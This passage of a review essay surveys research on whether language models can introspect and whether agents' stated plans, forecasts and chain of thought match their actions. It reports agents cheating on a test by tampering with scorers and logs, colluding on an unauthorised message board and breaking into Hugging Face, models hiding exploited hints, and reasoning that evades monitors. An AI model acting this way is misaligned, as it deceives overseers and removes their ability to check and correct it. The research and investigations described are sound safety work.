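Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so independent groups have repeated the main experiment on models with public weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports tests of 821 concepts on two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often detected a planted concept and gave no false alarms, but they were much worse at identifying it. "Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

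If the models had partial access to the planted concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, the wrong guesses were common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the researchers had planted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model first detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. When it guesses correctly, it does so because the planted vector has pushed it towards the word.

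Their other experiments fit this account. When they stopped adding the vector before Qwen began its reply, Qwen still detected the concept about as often but mentioned it much less at later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer, as though the vector took time to overcome the default. Having the model say the planted word earlier in the conversation improved its ability to name the concept more than its ability to notice one.

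Lederman and Mahowald also found more bias towards "yes" than Lindsey had. At many layers, injecting a concept into Qwen made it as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one layer where the original question did stand apart, Qwen still claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 per cent of its coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still count the effect as introspection because Qwen said "yes" to the original question more often than to these. Their conclusion is notable because Mahowald also co-wrote the negative study of linguistic knowledge.

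Singh and colleagues question whether detection is about the model's internal state. In the usual experiment, a model is in an unusual state exactly when researchers have altered its activations, so it can answer correctly by detecting only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. They also point out that accurate reports would not prove self-monitoring. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large could detect interventions reliably without monitoring the model's state as such.

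Lindsey has some contrary evidence. He planted a word while Claude read a sentence, and Claude could often name the word when asked what it was thinking about and repeat the sentence exactly when asked. So Claude does not simply confuse planted concepts with text. But it never had to decide whether an odd state came from the text or from an intervention, and Singh and colleagues could not test the model Lindsey used because they had no access to it.

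### Where the "yes" comes from

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Google's Gemma3-27B. They found a group of features, which they call *gates*, that make the model answer no by default. The gate they studied most closely is very active in ordinary conversations and becomes less active as the planted vector gets stronger. Very many other features, earlier in the network, respond to planted vectors and suppress the gates, and the model can answer yes once the gates' activity is low enough.

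Resetting the leading gates to their ordinary levels while a concept was planted reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When the gates' activity from trials with a planted concept was copied into conversations with nothing planted, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Features that directly promoted "yes" made no meaningful difference.

The model is also not just responding to concepts that resemble "yes". If it were, reversing a vector that it detected should make it say no. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and planted the difference between the two in each direction. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, the model detected both directions.

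This mechanism helps to explain the apples. Some of the earlier features respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the planted concept is granite, while others are general. They all act on the same few gates, which register roughly how unusual the state is but not its subject. Naming the concept depends on largely separate processing in later layers, so a model can correctly detect a planted concept without identifying it.

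The ability to tell planted trials from ordinary ones appeared only in *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Macar and colleagues tested versions of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B from each stage. The version trained to imitate good answers gave many false alarms. The next version had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and it was the first to combine moderate detection with almost no false alarms. Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, it detected concepts far more often:

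| Model | Study | Noticed a planted concept | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Lindsey | Not separated | About 20% | None in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 3.6–53.9%, by layer | 1.3–13.9% | None in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4.3–31.7%, by layer | 0.7–12.9% | None in 50 trials |
| Gemma3-27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
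| Gemma3-27B, refusal removed | Macar and colleagues | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma3-27B before post-training | Macar and colleagues | About 40% | Not separated | 42.3% |

The rates can't be used to rank the results because the groups used different strengths, layers and prompts, and Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent replies. False alarms also matter. The untrained Gemma in the last row answered yes for about 40 per cent of planted concepts, but at least as often when no concept was planted.

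These studies make it hard to argue that models only appear to detect planted concepts because they are biased towards "yes". It is still unclear whether this detection counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a distinct process that represents the model's own states, and they cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step. The gates could be such a process, or a general response to text that doesn't fit its context, which would be useful for ordinary prediction.

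### Models that notice nothing

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight public models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion weights did not detect changes to their own activations. He altered these while a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question and asked it whether anything had changed. He scored the answers by the probability that a model gives a stronger "yes" on an altered run than on an unaltered one, counting ties as half. A model that guesses or always says yes scores 0.5. The score across 11,216 pairs of runs was 0.5007.

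The models did contain information about whether they had been altered. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the intervention, a probe could tell altered from unaltered runs with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy, and in the last layer before the reply it made no errors on new runs. A model that he fine-tuned to report such changes got all 200 test runs right, so the method could detect accurate reports. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower after an intervention. Scored in the same way, its confidence reached 0.647. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the words.

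His result contradicts the others less than it seems to. The public models in the table above are all larger than his, although Macar and colleagues found that removing refusal also raised detection in models with as few as 8 billion weights. Ferrara also altered several kinds of internal component, whereas the other groups planted the vector of a familiar word. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between a model's internal state and its reports. By default, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights almost never reported a concept planted earlier in the conversation, though its middle layers showed signs of having registered one. Macar and colleagues report that detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent when the prompt included an accurate account of how models might introspect.

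The same kind of text had the opposite effect on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, lowering its accuracy from 75.2 per cent to 37.9 per cent. An inspector who gets a "no" therefore can't tell whether the model has nothing to report or she asked in the wrong way. She would first need to test each way of asking on planted states, and a new model might need a different way of asking.

### Training models to explain themselves

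Developers could also train models to report their internal states. Lederman and Mahowald list several projects that have done this, including *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) by Belinda Li and colleagues. Macar and colleagues report that Joshua Rivera and David Africa's fine-tuning raised the detection of planted vectors to as much as 95.5 per cent, and correct naming to 71.2 per cent, for concepts that the training had not included. There were no false alarms, but the training weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations in every conversation. This raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on new concepts, again without false alarms, and seemed mostly to strengthen an existing mechanism.

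A model's success after training is weak evidence of what it could do before. Singh and colleagues leave fine-tuned models out of their study because the training may build a mechanism for one task. An inspector could accept such a mechanism as long as the report depended on the state it described. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses this dependence, using simple internal signals chosen so that researchers can check which route a report takes. It also finds that the components that detect planted anomalies help to report signals the model produces itself. Nobody plants concepts in a model during normal use, so this finding offers some reassurance that the mechanism studied in those experiments has a wider role.

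Binder and colleagues' question about behaviour also applies to a model's computations. If another model can learn to describe them just as well, self-report has no special authority, and an inspector might prefer the other model because it has less opportunity to mislead her. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* leaves this question open for models without fine-tuning, and suggests training a separate explainer to predict what the original model would report. Ferrara's probe is a simpler alternative to self-report. It detected whether he had intervened by reading the activations directly, and a trained self-report would improve on it mainly by answering questions for which nobody had built a probe.

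### Questioning a model during an intervention

All these experiments ask a fixed question and score the reply. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, instead propose *agentic interpretability*, in which a model actively helps a person understand it over a conversation of many turns. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where she is confused, while she builds her own picture of how the model works.

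The "open-model surgery" that Kim and colleagues describe comes closest to inspection. Researchers would disable connections or strengthen activations while talking to the model, and ask it to explain what had changed. Kim and colleagues compare this to brain surgery on an awake patient, who talks so that the surgeons can find out what each area does. Deception would be difficult for the model, because its explanations would have to agree with whatever the interventions revealed.

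Kim and colleagues propose this approach without testing it in an experiment. They acknowledge that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account, and that models often do not know why they do well or badly. For models that are skilled at deception, they recommend methods that do not depend on the model's cooperation. The approach is also hard to evaluate, because each person asks different questions and that person's replies become part of the method.

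They do not define failure, but their suggestions and the experiments above imply some tests. One failure would be an explanation that the intervention contradicts. Lindsey's forced replies are a small example. After he planted "bread", Claude accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Lindsey knew the word had come from him, but someone who had only the conversation might have found the explanation convincing.

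The model would also fail if it described a change that the researchers had only pretended to make. Such sham interventions take almost no effort, and without them a model that often reports changes would seem good at detecting them. Kim and colleagues also suggest measuring a person's understanding of the model by whether she can predict what it will do in new cases. If she predicts no better after the conversation than someone who has read only the model's ordinary outputs, she has learned nothing useful from its explanations, even if she feels she understands it better.

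### Possible actions and passing states

Craik's phrase about an organism's "own possible actions" fits only some of what these models report. Binder and colleagues' questions fit it best, since they are about what the model would do if it received a certain prompt. But if the models answer by simulating themselves, the network serves as its own model, and an inspector would find no separate component describing its abilities or tendencies to read or correct.

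The models that Betley and Plunkett's groups trained report lasting dispositions, which influence many possible actions without determining any particular one. An inspector who learns that a model seeks risk, or weights light at 0.6, can predict its choices in new situations. If the report depended on the same weights as the choices, it would come closer than anything else here to an action-guiding self-model that can be expressed in words.

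A planted concept such as "bread" is a passing state, unrelated to anything the model is about to do. A model that detected every planted concept might still be unable to say how it would respond to a threat or an instruction. The forced replies do concern an action, but that action has already been taken.

The strongest evidence is therefore the least useful for predicting behaviour. Researchers can be sure what caused a report when they plant the state themselves, but they have mostly planted states that lead to no action. The rhyming experiments suggest a way to test reports about a planted state that does lead to action. Researchers could insert "green" at the end of the first line, which would make Claude likely to end the couplet with that word. Before Claude wrote the second line, they could ask it which word the line will end on. Someone who had read only the first line would probably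 guess "rabbit". If Claude said "green" when it was going to write "green", and "rabbit" when the insertion had failed, it would be reporting a plan.

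## How well working agents' stated plans and forecasts match their actions

Agents built on language models often write down what they are going to do before they do it. A coding agent, for example, may estimate its chances of fixing a bug and list the files it means to change. This text is the easiest candidate for an inspectable self-model because anyone can read it without probes or access to the weights. Laboratory experiments on introspection leave open whether such text reports the states that guide an agent or is only a plausible description. With working agents, researchers can at least compare the text with what happens next.

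### Forecasts of success

An agent's forecast of its own success is a small part of its self-model, because it depends on the agent's abilities as well as the task. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. An agent's success is harder to predict because it depends on a long series of actions.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. Before the work began, an agent that could read the code but not run it estimated the probability that another agent built on the same model would succeed. After that other agent had written a solution, a reviewer, also built on the same model, gave a new estimate. In a variant, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving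 its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast before the work | Average forecast after it | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average is too high. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it succeeds at 70 per cent of the tasks to which it gives a 70 per cent chance, and likewise for other figures. The Brier score measures the error of a set of forecasts as the average squared difference between each forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

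*Brier score = average of (p − y)²*

Suppose GPT-5.2-Codex had forecast 70 per cent for every task. Each of its 35 successes would add (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and each of its 65 failures would add 0.7², or 0.49. The score, where lower is better, would be (35 × 0.09 + 65 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.35. Its real forecasts varied from task to task and scored 0.33. Someone who forecast 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, and someone who used a log of the agent's work on similar tasks to forecast 35 per cent every time would have scored 0.23. By this measure the agent's forecasts fail the reading test, because simple outside evidence predicts its success better.

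The person who always says 35 per cent is calibrated but cannot tell anyone which tasks to give the agent. Kaddour and colleagues also measured how often a solved task had received a higher forecast than an unsolved one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. For forecasts made before the work, the figure was 62 per cent for GPT, 64 for Claude and 53 for Gemini. For forecasts by reviewers who had seen the solutions, it was 58, 55 and 51. With so few solved tasks, these drops could be due to chance, but seeing the solution did not help much.

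In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, reviewing the finished solution made the forecast worse. Before the work began, the forecaster gave the agent a 45 per cent chance of success and pointed out that it might not know the exact name of an option in the browser's engine. The reviewer saw a tidy solution and raised the estimate to 82 per cent, but the solution failed. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates. For GPT, however, it lowered them about equally for good and bad solutions, so correcting GPT's ordinary forecasts for overconfidence worked better.

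### Whether models act on their forecasts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested was overconfident about its ability to solve tasks. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though within the Claude family they tended to be.

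They also tested whether the forecasts were related to the models' actions. Each model received nine consecutive offers of work. For each one it accepted, it earned a dollar if its program was correct and lost a dollar if it was incorrect. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. A model that forecasts a 70 per cent chance of success has expected earnings of 40 cents from an offer, and so has good reason to accept.

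All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own forecasts, but the decisions were poor because the forecasts were too high. This suggests that the forecasts are part of a self-model that guides action. But the researchers asked for the forecast and the decision together, so both could have come from the same impression of the task. A stronger test would change the forecast and check whether the decision also changed.

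By its fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half, but its stated forecasts had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. The same figures would also fit a model whose choices responded to its losses faster than its forecasts did.

### Forecasts during the work

Agents do not reliably judge their chances of success better once they have begun a task. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every tool call on 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models, which developers train to deliberate at length in writing, did no better than the others.

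Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall instead. The average forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 was 58 per cent a quarter of the way through its tasks and 17 per cent at the three-quarter mark, which is below its true success rate. It fell about as much on the tasks that the agent went on to solve. The studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different models and the forecasts in Kaddour and colleagues' study came from a second copy of the model that read the record of the work. Getting further through a task does not reliably help a model judge whether it will succeed, although some models did become better at telling success from failure, including Gemini 3 Pro and most of the OpenAI models in the earlier study.

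Training can improve the forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks, rewarding it when its confidence matched the final outcome. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. Much of this improvement came from the model learning that it usually failed. Its average confidence dropped from 47.5 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent, and only 5.7 per cent of steps belonged to successful attempts.

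The model also learned to recognise, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. But when it tried the same task several times, it was no better than before at telling which attempts would succeed. A similar experiment with text adventure games did find some improvement at this in the first few steps. So for the household tasks, the model had learned which tasks are hard for it. This helps in deciding what to delegate, but an outsider could learn the same from its past results.

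Hathidara compared the trained model's confidence with a simple outside predictor that used only how many steps the agent had taken and how much it had written. On recorded attempts, the simple predictor did better in two of three environments. Long attempts usually failed, so the step count was a strong clue to the outcome. The count gives no information at the start of an attempt, and there the trained model had a real advantage.

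### Forecasts of time

Agents are also poor at predicting how long they will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a 222-task test of some of the strongest current models, compared each agent's forecast with a separate run with no time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median run took 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6, 2.9 and 3.8 respectively. Most were too high, so an agent can overestimate both its chance of success and the time it will need.

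When the researchers asked the agents to work for a set time, Astra finished within 5 per cent of it in 63 per cent of runs, and Fable in only 4 per cent. An agent with a clock can meet a deadline without knowing how long the task needs. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish the task and then sleep until the time was up. Fable, which was supposed to work on one question for 75 seconds, thought for ten minutes before checking the clock. It then explained fluently that it wanted to pace itself to the time allowed, but this had very little to do with its behaviour, since that time had already passed and it took about another five minutes to answer.

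After a run, the agents could estimate quite accurately how long it had taken, as long as the record contained timestamps and similar clues. When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. The agents had apparently worked out the duration from the record, as any reader could, and had no privileged access to it. Earlier agents did badly even at estimating how long a finished task had taken. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), GPT-4o claimed "30 seconds" for tasks that had run for 10 minutes.

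### Planted hints

A model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts, can contain a whole plan, whereas a forecast is a single number. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret models.

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then switches to A when the researchers ask again and add that a professor thinks the answer is A. The hint probably changed the answer, so the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

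*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged such cues much more often than ordinary models did. Later that year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported lower rates of acknowledgement with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six kinds on 12 models with public weights. The table gives its lowest and highest results.

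| Model | Study | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | Chua and Evans | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |

The results depend heavily on the test, as the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 show, and also on how researchers score the reasoning. In an earlier analysis, Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The kind of hint also mattered, with models acknowledging 53.9 per cent of hints that appealed to a user's opinion but only 35.5 per cent of those that relied on consistency. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of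 the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will miss most of them.

Young recounts that when Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. This is the result most relevant to agents, because it suggests that an agent that has learned a shortcut through training may be less likely to mention it. The test is also becoming harder to run. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used planted hints much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all, which leaves few cases for checking whether its reasoning mentions them.

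Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than misleading, since a short narrative cannot include everything that happens in a network. When they let models write more, the models mentioned the hint far more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. The objection is fair, but an incomplete text does not help an inspector much if it omits the influence she needed to know about.

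### Reasoning that the task requires

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, offers a stronger reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, and asking whether it contains enough for developers to monitor models in practice. A person can multiply 7 by 8 in her head and then give any explanation she likes, but to multiply two six-digit numbers she has to write down intermediate results, which anyone can follow.

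Models can answer most of the hinted questions without writing out any reasoning, so the reasoning they do write may only justify an answer they have already computed. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025, with supporting experiments, that reasoning is much more revealing when a model needs it to reach the answer. Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues found that monitors that read coding agents' reasoning reliably caught the agents cheating.

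Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that the argument has an important gap. They gave models patient records to diagnose and removed one item at a time, such as the patient's sex. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. If a model is right with probability *p₁* when the record includes the item and *p₀* when it does not, the item must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

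*R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁*

For example, if removing the patient's sex lowers the share of correct answers from 50 to 40 per cent, then *R* is 0.2, and the reasoning behind at least a fifth of the correct answers should mention the patient's sex. In thyroid cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of a Qwen model's correct answers, and another item in the record influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never gave either as an influence.

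The researchers tested whether the model had worked through the laboratory values in writing and then silently taken the patient's sex into account at the end. For each of the two items, they took reasoning that the model had written without it and cut the reasoning off where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the item to the record, left the reasoning unchanged, and made the model answer. Adding the item at this stage produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the other item. So both items had mostly acted by shaping the written reasoning, even though the reasoning hardly ever acknowledged them.

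Bürger and colleagues suspect that an influence can be read reliably only when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it. They have not tested this, and their experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion weights. If they are right, an agent's reasoning should reveal a complicated scheme more often than a preference. For example, an agent choosing a supplier might write out every stage of the purchase without mentioning that it favours one brand.

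Researchers can also edit the reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. Young describes experiments in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. The answers depended on the reasoning considerably more on some tasks than on others. A written plan can therefore pass the test of causal use on one task and fail it on another.

### Explaining the attack on Hugging Face

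In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's early account, as reported by The Decoder, was that the agents did this to steal solutions to the test. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research then examined the agents' reasoning, messages and actions, and reached a different view of the motive.

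*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company's blog, the investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring program worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

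The break-in alone was consistent with either motive. The difference matters to a developer because better protection for the solutions would not stop an agent that wanted to understand the scorer. One agent that stayed out of the attack also recorded a reason, describing another agent's uploads as malicious.

The investigators used these records to explain the behaviour after the event, which is easier than predicting it. They knew what had happened and could look for passages that led up to it. To know whether those passages would have given a useful warning, they would also need to know how often agents write similar passages and then do nothing harmful.

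A match between what an agent wrote and what it did also doesn't prove that the writing caused the action. The same tendency might lead an agent both to write "find out how the scorer works" and to attack, much as the robot's steering circuit drove both its wheels and the lamp on its roof. Researchers could test this by restarting the agent from that point with the sentence changed. An incident provides no such comparison, and no matching group of agents worked without the message board. The record of events also needs checking, because noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fakes.

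The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. According to the copy of their report on beSpacific (2026), three people worked at OpenAI over a total of six days and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. They state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Some readers still objected to the restrictions on access. Three people could study only part of such a large record in six days, and outsiders cannot check which parts they chose.

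In a June progress report, METR (2026) grades incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it *knowingly* exceeded what the user intended. An action by itself rarely shows what an agent knew, so the grade can depend on the agent's stated reasoning, which may be incomplete.

### GPT-6 Astra

The reasoning of newer models may become less informative. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its model card reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions.

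OpenAI bases that conclusion largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model can therefore behave better while its reasoning reveals less, which makes it harder to tell whether the absence of visible misbehaviour means there was none. OpenAI tested its own model and chose which results to publish, but the warning is still credible because the company had little to gain from announcing that its new model was harder to monitor.

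OpenAI reportedly built Astra with looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this had not necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, but they feared that competitors would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

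## What an inspectable self-model adds to self-understanding and control

A standard for readable reasoning would mainly help people who monitor an agent, but the agent could also read its own self-model. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", described what such a self-model should contain long before anyone built agents from language models.

### The facts McCarthy wanted a robot to know

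McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, asked what a robot would have to know about its own mind to do everyday tasks for people. He used "conscious" in a practical sense, and in a later version of the paper he called information conscious if the robot can observe it and so learn something about it.

The simplest design comes from a book review, *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, in which McCarthy (1995) imagines a robot that stores all its beliefs as sentences in a logical language. A sentence has to enter a small part of the memory, the robot's "consciousness", before the robot can reason with it. The robot acts deliberately when it infers that it should. Some of the sentences are about the robot itself, and for a delivery robot they might look like this:

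| What the fact is about | Example | What the robot can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Its body and equipment | "My battery is at 20 per cent" | Choose a route past a charger |
| What it does not know | "I don't know whether the lift is working" | Go and look |
| Its past beliefs and actions | "At nine I believed the left corridor was clear" | Work out when the corridor became blocked |
| Its intentions | "I intend to go right" | Ignore a door that matters only on the left |
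| Where a belief came from | "I believe this because camera 2 showed it" | Drop the belief if camera 2 is faulty |
| Its choices | "I can go left, go right or wait" | Compare them |

Many ordinary programs already contain some of this information but cannot reason about it. The delivery robot might keep a list of goals (deliver the parcel, reach the loading bay, turn right) and always carry out the last one. In *Todd Moody's Zombies*, McCarthy (1997) points out that such a list must be "observable and not merely obeyable". If the robot can only obey the list, it will turn right even if somebody has already collected the parcel, because it cannot conclude that the turn is now pointless.

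The origins of a robot's beliefs matter because most of its useful beliefs are provisional. A robot that sees an empty corridor assumes it can drive through, but new evidence may overturn that assumption. Software of the time already recorded which beliefs depended on which others, but not as sentences that a program could reason with.

A logical robot can show that it knows a telephone number by deducing the number from its beliefs. Showing that it doesn't know the number is harder, because it has to establish that the number cannot be deduced. This requires establishing that its beliefs are consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction. But Gödel proved that a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy's solution is to have the robot conclude only that, if its beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them, which is enough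 reason to look it up.

A robot can also hold beliefs about the limits of its own awareness. *Notes on Self-Awareness* (McCarthy, 2004) gives the example of a machine that knows it will notice whenever its battery is low. If a sensor breaks, the machine should believe that its battery could be low without its noticing. It can then recharge on a schedule instead of waiting for a warning.

In McCarthy's design, the robot acts on the same sentences that describe its intentions. At least for deliberate actions, this makes its explanations less likely to diverge from its behavior than those of a robot with a separate "model of self". But he admitted that a purely logical robot would be inefficient, and in 1995 no program had this kind of consciousness.

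Access to its own internal states is not enough to make a machine self-aware. A neural network could receive a complete list of its activations and still be unable to tell from them that it was about to turn right. McCarthy expected machines to surpass people in self-awareness because a program can have access to every part of its own memory, but he also noted that what a robot knows about its situation cannot be expressed in terms of its most basic internal states.

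### What an agent gains and loses by doubting itself

A robot that treats its self-model as a model can correct it, as the four-legged robot did after losing part of a leg. Such a robot can also act on a doubt before anything has gone wrong, as McCarthy's machine does when its battery sensor breaks.

These checks take time and energy. They can also make the self-model worse, because a robot that gets an unexpected result may change its model of itself when its model of the world is wrong. For example, if its wheels slip on a wet floor and it concludes that its motors have weakened, it will apply too much power when it returns to a dry floor. A robot that never revised its model of its motors would avoid this mistake, but it would also miss a real fault.

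Unlike an unconscious robot, a conscious agent might lose something more important, its sense of self. In the 2018 interview, Metzinger says that psychedelic drugs can bring people close to "global opacity", in which they experience the whole world as a model. If this extends to the self-model, a person may no longer feel certain that she exists. He also describes intermediate stages in which she still feels located in space but no longer feels that she controls her own thoughts.

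### Artificial suffering

Metzinger worries more about machines whose self-models remain transparent. In the interview, he says a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a self-model, can represent some states as bad for it, and has a transparent self-model, which forces it to identify with those bad states. A person in pain, for example, cannot treat the pain as a reading on an instrument, because she experiences it as her own.

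In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on "synthetic phenomenology", the creation of conscious experience in machines. In 2018 he had recommended that the European Union ban research that aims at or risks producing it. He fears that people could copy a suffering system very rapidly, and points out that such systems would have no legal status or political representation.

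Some of the features on Metzinger's list also make a self-model useful. His examples of bad states include a system's representation that it is losing control or that its parts are working together less well, and a robot needs to represent something similar to notice damage. On his account, such representations are harmless without consciousness. The transparency condition also suggests a possible safeguard, since a conscious machine that could recognise its distress as part of a model would not be forced to identify with it. The machine would have to recognise this by attending to its self-model, because theoretical knowledge would not be enough.

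*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument is unsound as it stands because it rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. If the error is applying the language of experience to machines at all, there is no risk of machine suffering to guard against. But showing that this is an error would require a good theory of what can be conscious, and Metzinger urges caution because nobody has one. He also admits that nobody knows whether his four conditions are sufficient.

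Others ask whether machines could have the benefits of pain without the suffering. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) considers whether something else could regulate behaviour as pain does, but raises doubts. McCarthy was more optimistic. He thought robots would need many of the intellectual qualities of human consciousness but few or none of the emotional ones, if people chose to build them that way. A delivery robot can give "my wheel is damaged" the highest priority without anything that looks like distress. It is less clear whether a conscious machine could give a bad state that much influence over its behaviour without suffering.

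The proposed ban would be hard to apply. Metzinger wants governments to fund research on computational models of consciousness and suffering, but a researcher who builds such a model to test it may run the risk the ban is meant to prevent. It would also be hard to tell when someone had broken the ban. In 2009 Metzinger proposed a demanding test, in which a machine has to argue convincingly for its own theory of consciousness. Language models have since learned from much human writing on the subject, so a persuasive argument from one is now weak evidence that it is conscious.

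### Networks that become simpler by predicting themselves

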